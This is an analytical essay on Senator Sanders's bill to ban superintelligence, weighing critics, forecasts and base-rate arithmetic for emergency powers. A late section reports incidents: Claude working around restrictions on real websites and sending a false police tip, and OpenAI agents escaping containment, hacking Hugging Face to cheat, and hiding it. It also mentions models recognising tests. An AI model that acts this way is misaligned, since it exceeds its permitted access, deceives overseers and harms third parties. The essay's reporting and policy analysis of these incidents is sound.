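The speech gave nobody new power, because only a president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that no vote followed and that the bill had not advanced since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, though a president could veto it.

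In the Copenhagen School's terms, Sanders made a securitizing move that its audience has not yet accepted. He spoke mainly on behalf of humanity, and *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes a political strategy built around human survival. But Sanders asked legislators to debate and pass a statute, as critics of presidential emergencies usually recommend, rather than asking the president to use standby powers. So objections to unchecked executive power have less force against his bill than objections to its evidence and scope.

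Some of the evidence in Sanders's speech was weak. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that the November outages, which disrupted banks, air travel and a National Security Agency communications system, may be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in essential services. According to the Associated Press, the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Sanders also cited November's local votes, in which 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres passed, but people have many reasons to oppose a data centre near their homes, most of them unrelated to extinction.

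He compared AI to an unsafe toy that injures children and to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, both of which officials would investigate or close. In both examples officials act after somebody has been hurt, whereas the bill would apply beforehand, like the rule that a company must prove a medicine safe before selling it. That is a respectable model for a law, but it relies on regulators being able to run a trial and count the side effects, which nobody can do for superintelligence.

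### Whether the ban covers AI already in use

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold, which GPT-4 probably exceeded in 2023, is a tenth of the one in Biden's reporting rules. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

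The text defines superintelligence as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it more broadly, including systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A developer could reasonably argue about whether current models already meet that description.

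The bill's clause on "precursor" traits causes more trouble. In November, Del Schlangen objected in Reason that the bill would outlaw today's AI because of what future systems might do. The clause lists six traits that its drafters thought "could lead to" superintelligence, and it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any one of them. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list.

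The quoted text supports Schlangen. A court might decide that a model which automates many research tasks does not automate the whole process, but there is much less room for argument about hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds two other traits that current models plausibly have, the ability to deceive humans and to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, which is true, since a simple spam filter has none of these traits, but he also described the precursor clause as a ban.

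Sanders and Casar could reply that they mean to stop today's frontier models because those are the models that worry them. In that case the clause does what they want, but the bill's title describes it poorly to voters. Because the bill also uses the word "possess", a university that had downloaded a capable open model could be breaking the law without having trained anything, and open models are only months behind closed ones. Schlangen adds that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases.

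Congress could fix the clause without giving up the ban. According to Stan, the bill's section-by-section summary treats one of the six traits, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign. If the law treated all six that way, finding one would prompt an inspection rather than count as a crime. Casar has since said on a podcast that he would like a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. Such a bill would need to define the term, which appears only once in the current bill, without a definition.

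Some people who share the sponsors' fears also have doubts about the bill. Although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative to treating AI as an emergency. Kapoor also led the research on the marginal risk of open models. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades and under human control. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and adopting those products. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but a hospital takes years to trust it with patients, and this delay gives people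 time to find faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they might be wrong and ask what a government should do when experts disagree this much. They prefer policies that would help no matter who turns out to be right. They aim for resilience, which is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against hacking all strengthen it. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence, such as restricting who may build powerful models, would make matters worse if AI is a normal technology, because they concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that one failure or abuse affects everybody.

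This argument is strong against the precursor clause, which would do a lot of damage if its premise were false. It is weaker on speed, because hospitals adopt new tools slowly out of caution that criminals don't share, and a system can break out of a test before anyone has adopted it. Resilience also depends on a society surviving the first disaster and being able to learn from it.

The two sides have since moved closer. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with members of the AI Futures Project, which had forecast superhuman AI by 2027. Both groups agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it came soon, and that governments should build the capacity to track what AI companies are doing. They still disagree, mainly about whether AI that capable is close, and evidence can change people's minds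 about that.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, breaks the case that AI could cause human extinction into three steps: AI improves itself in a runaway process, this produces a superintelligence, and the superintelligence has lethal goals. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the first step in 1965, and El Louadi finds no example of it in the sixty years since. People invented every major advance between 2023 and 2025, and performance rose smoothly as companies spent more on compute. El Louadi classes lost jobs, bias and concentrated power as observable risks, and runaway improvement and hostile superintelligence as speculative ones. He argues that attention to the speculative risks distracts from the observable ones.

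One of El Louadi's charts shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on a general knowledge test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. These figures don't establish diminishing returns, because the test has a maximum score of 100 per cent. By 2025 the best models were getting around nine answers in ten right, so their gains had to shrink whatever was happening to their abilities.

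Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is also weaker evidence against one than it sounds. For most of that time no program could write useful software, let alone improve an AI model, so an explosion could not have occurred. Only the years since 2023 are relevant, and the review ends in November 2025. A year later METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. This is the beginning of the feedback that El Louadi could not find, though it is not a runaway process.

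### Panic, Covid and existing law

An essay in New Humanist examines fear of AI as a possible moral panic. In a moral panic, members of an elite present some group or thing as a "folk devil", stir up hostility towards it, and push legislators into hasty laws that are hard to undo. The essay also draws on the psychological idea of a sacred value, a commitment so strong that people stop weighing costs against benefits. On this account, campaigners who sincerely think they are saving humanity may treat every objection as a detail, and so write worse laws than less committed campaigners would.

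The bill has some features the theory predicts. Its sponsors chose severe penalties, including what they call a "corporate death penalty", and set no end date for the pause. Public fear has also grown. The share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023. According to Giella, about two in three Americans now see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

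But fear would also grow if the danger were real and people were noticing it, so polls cannot show whether a panic is under way. The theory describes how frightened people behave, and a critic still has to show that their fear is unwarranted. The essay in *New Humanist* does not claim to show this. It also treats weak regulation as a danger, because companies lobby against rules and frustrated campaigners might turn to violence.

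Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compares fears about AI to the response to the pandemic and writes that "rushed regulation is bad regulation". The comparison is useful to more than just sceptics, because Covid killed millions of people and governments were right that there was an emergency. The lasting arguments are about school closures, vaccine mandates and how long the emergency powers remained. Biden's attempt to cancel student debt under the Covid emergency is a good example of what critics fear, because officials misused powers they had been given to deal with a real danger.

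Lind mainly argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under Biden, said something similar in September. Khan pointed out that prosecutors can already charge companies that release dangerous products. Lind also rejects the idea that there is "one" AI to regulate, since AI is used in medicine, finance and war, and each already has its own rules. Lind is also skeptical of letting the industry regulate itself, because self-regulation has mostly succeeded in fields such as video games, where little can go wrong.

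Regulating AI by sector is sensible for most uses. A hospital's diagnostic software and an army's targeting software need different rules, and a national declaration about "AI" would be too crude for both. But a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector. If it starts attacking computer networks, medical and banking regulators may each think the problem is someone else's. Courts can punish a company afterwards, which gives it a reason to be careful, but few could stop an attack within hours.

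### Incidents, tests and forecasts in late 2026

By December 2026 there was more evidence to argue about than when these critics began writing, including incidents that had already happened. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July one version sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, and the police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

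Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a more alarming case, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts open models, to find answers to an assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

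These incidents show that AI agents sometimes escape the environments their developers build for them, but not that the agents wanted power, since cheating on a test doesn't require that. The incidents would justify a duty to report such events quickly, an inspection, or an order to keep a particular system off the internet until its developer fixed the fault. California's 24-hour reporting rule would not have covered the false tip, which put nobody in immediate danger. A nationwide moratorium would require more evidence, such as evidence that every laboratory's models had the same fault and that no developer could contain it.

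Cyberattacks provide the clearest evidence of harm, but people carry them out. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many are thought to involve AI. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The attackers often used cheap open models, which an American pause on training could not recall, so the attacks are a better argument for repairing software than for an emergency power over developers.

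METR's estimate, by contrast, measures what models can do. Test results can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but they can also mislead. A model that finds a flaw in a practice network may fail against a defended one, and a model that passes may have recognised that it was being tested. A failed test could reasonably support delaying one release, or a short provisional order that lapses unless independent testers repeat the result. It would not be a good reason to destroy model weights, because a later test might show that the first was wrong.

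On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its AI forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

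Even the more cautious of these forecasters puts the chance of something extraordinary within a little over two years at about one in five. But these are forecasts of ability, and a superhuman system could turn out to be obedient. Predicting catastrophe also requires judging whether people could control such a system, and there is less data on that than on how fast AI is advancing.

Forecasts are still a good reason to hire testers, rehearse responses and draft a law in advance. Legislatures often act on forecasts, such as those about climate or pensions, and can revise the law when the forecast changes. But when an official seizes a company's chips based on a forecast, a judge has no fact about that company to check.

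### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a government adopts a trigger for emergency powers that is better than most. It goes off in 90 per cent of years with a real AI emergency and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of years without one. Even then, the chance that an alarm is right depends on how often real emergencies happen. The table shows what would happen over an imaginary 1,000 years.

| | Emergencies in 1% of years | Emergencies in 10% of years |
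|---|---|---|
| Years with a real emergency | 10 | 100 |
| Emergencies caught | 9 | 90 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 49.5 | 45 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 67% |

The trigger is the same in both columns. If emergencies are rare, five alarms in six are false, because there are many ordinary years in which a mistake can happen. If emergencies come about once a decade, one alarm in three is false. Two careful people could agree about every incident and test result in 2026 and still disagree about emergency powers, because they assume different rates of emergencies.

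Nobody knows which column is closer to the true rate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10 per cent if governments do not regulate it strongly. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35 per cent a year, and at that rate only 6 per cent of alarms would be correct. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks extinction from AI is less likely than an asteroid strike. Emergencies short of extinction should be more common, so the rate that matters for a shutdown power is higher than either estimate implies. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy because there is no past record or tested theory to base them on.

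Experience will not settle the matter soon. Consider a person who in 2023 thought yearly emergency rates of 1 per cent and 10 per cent equally likely, and who counts nothing between then and the end of 2026 as a real emergency. Four years without an emergency have a 96 per cent chance of occurring at the lower rate and a 66 per cent chance at the higher one, so that person should now give the lower rate a probability of about 59 per cent, up from 50. El Louadi is right that an absence of disasters should make people more sceptical, but four years without one should make them only slightly more sceptical. The rate may also be rising as models improve, which would make those years even weaker evidence about the next four.

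The damage done by each kind of error matters as much as how often it occurs. In the first column there are 5.5 false alarms for every emergency caught, so using the power is worthwhile only if catching a real emergency prevents more than 5.5 times the damage that a false alarm does. In the second column, it needs to prevent only more than half the damage of a false alarm. If suspending one model for two weeks costs its developer and customers $200 million, then even in the pessimistic first column the suspension is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $1.1 billion of harm in a real emergency. That is slightly more than the property damage in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe. At the first column's ratio, a moratorium that cost $200 billion would have to prevent more than $1.1 trillion in harm.

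### Safe or sorry

Sanders acknowledged to the Senate that some people would call him an alarmist and that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but he said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This precautionary argument has an obvious appeal. If a missed emergency could end human life, almost any number of false alarms is worth tolerating. A mistaken pause delays some useful technology until the government lifts it, whereas extinction is permanent. Yoshua Bengio makes a related point in *New Humanist*, where he says that people had decades to respond to climate change and may not have as long with AI.

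The argument works only if caution has few downsides, and sceptics dispute that. A long pause would delay the medical breakthroughs that Casar hopes for, and some patients would die waiting. A pause in one country might also let less careful developers in another take the lead. Casar says that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement for this reason, and the bill does direct the new department to seek one.

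The more serious reply is that emergency powers also carry catastrophic risks. The essay in *New Humanist* ends by asking for "no catastrophe, no tyranny" and treats the two as equally dangerous. A government that can shut down or take over the most capable AI systems could use those systems to watch its opponents, or keep control of them after the danger had passed. If a permanent dictatorship would be a disaster comparable to an AI catastrophe, then the argument for precaution applies to emergency powers as well as to AI.

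The same figures give a rough limit on how much abuse is acceptable. If the two disasters are equally bad, the power always works in a real emergency, and false alarms do no other harm, then the power does more good than harm as long as the chance that any one use leads to tyranny is smaller than the chance that the alarm is right. That limit is 15 per cent in the first column and 67 per cent in the second. If a shutdown works only half the time, because somebody has already copied the model, the limits fall to about 8 and 33 per cent.

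A 45-day suspension of one model, reviewed by a judge, would fall far below any of these limits, since it is hard to see how it could produce a dictatorship. A power to seize every laboratory's weights and chips for a year might not, because a president who held the country's most capable AI systems during an election would have the means and a motive to misuse them. The precautionary argument therefore supports narrow powers much better than broad ones, even for someone very worried about AI.

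The pause in the Sanders bill would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, but the bill sets no deadline for either. If the president or Congress disliked the department, the president could leave its posts empty or Congress could withhold its money. The pause would then continue even though no one had decided to extend it. Requiring Congress to vote again after a set date would remove this problem and keep most of the protection.

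Officials could also make the trigger stricter by requiring evidence about a specific system, such as a copy running where it should not be. Suppose this cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but also cut the share of real emergencies caught from 90 per cent to 60. If emergencies occur in 1 per cent of years, then over 1,000 years there would be about five false alarms instead of 50, and more than half of all alarms would be correct, but the government would miss four emergencies instead of one. Most civil libertarians would accept this trade-off, though someone who believes that a single miss could kill everybody would not.
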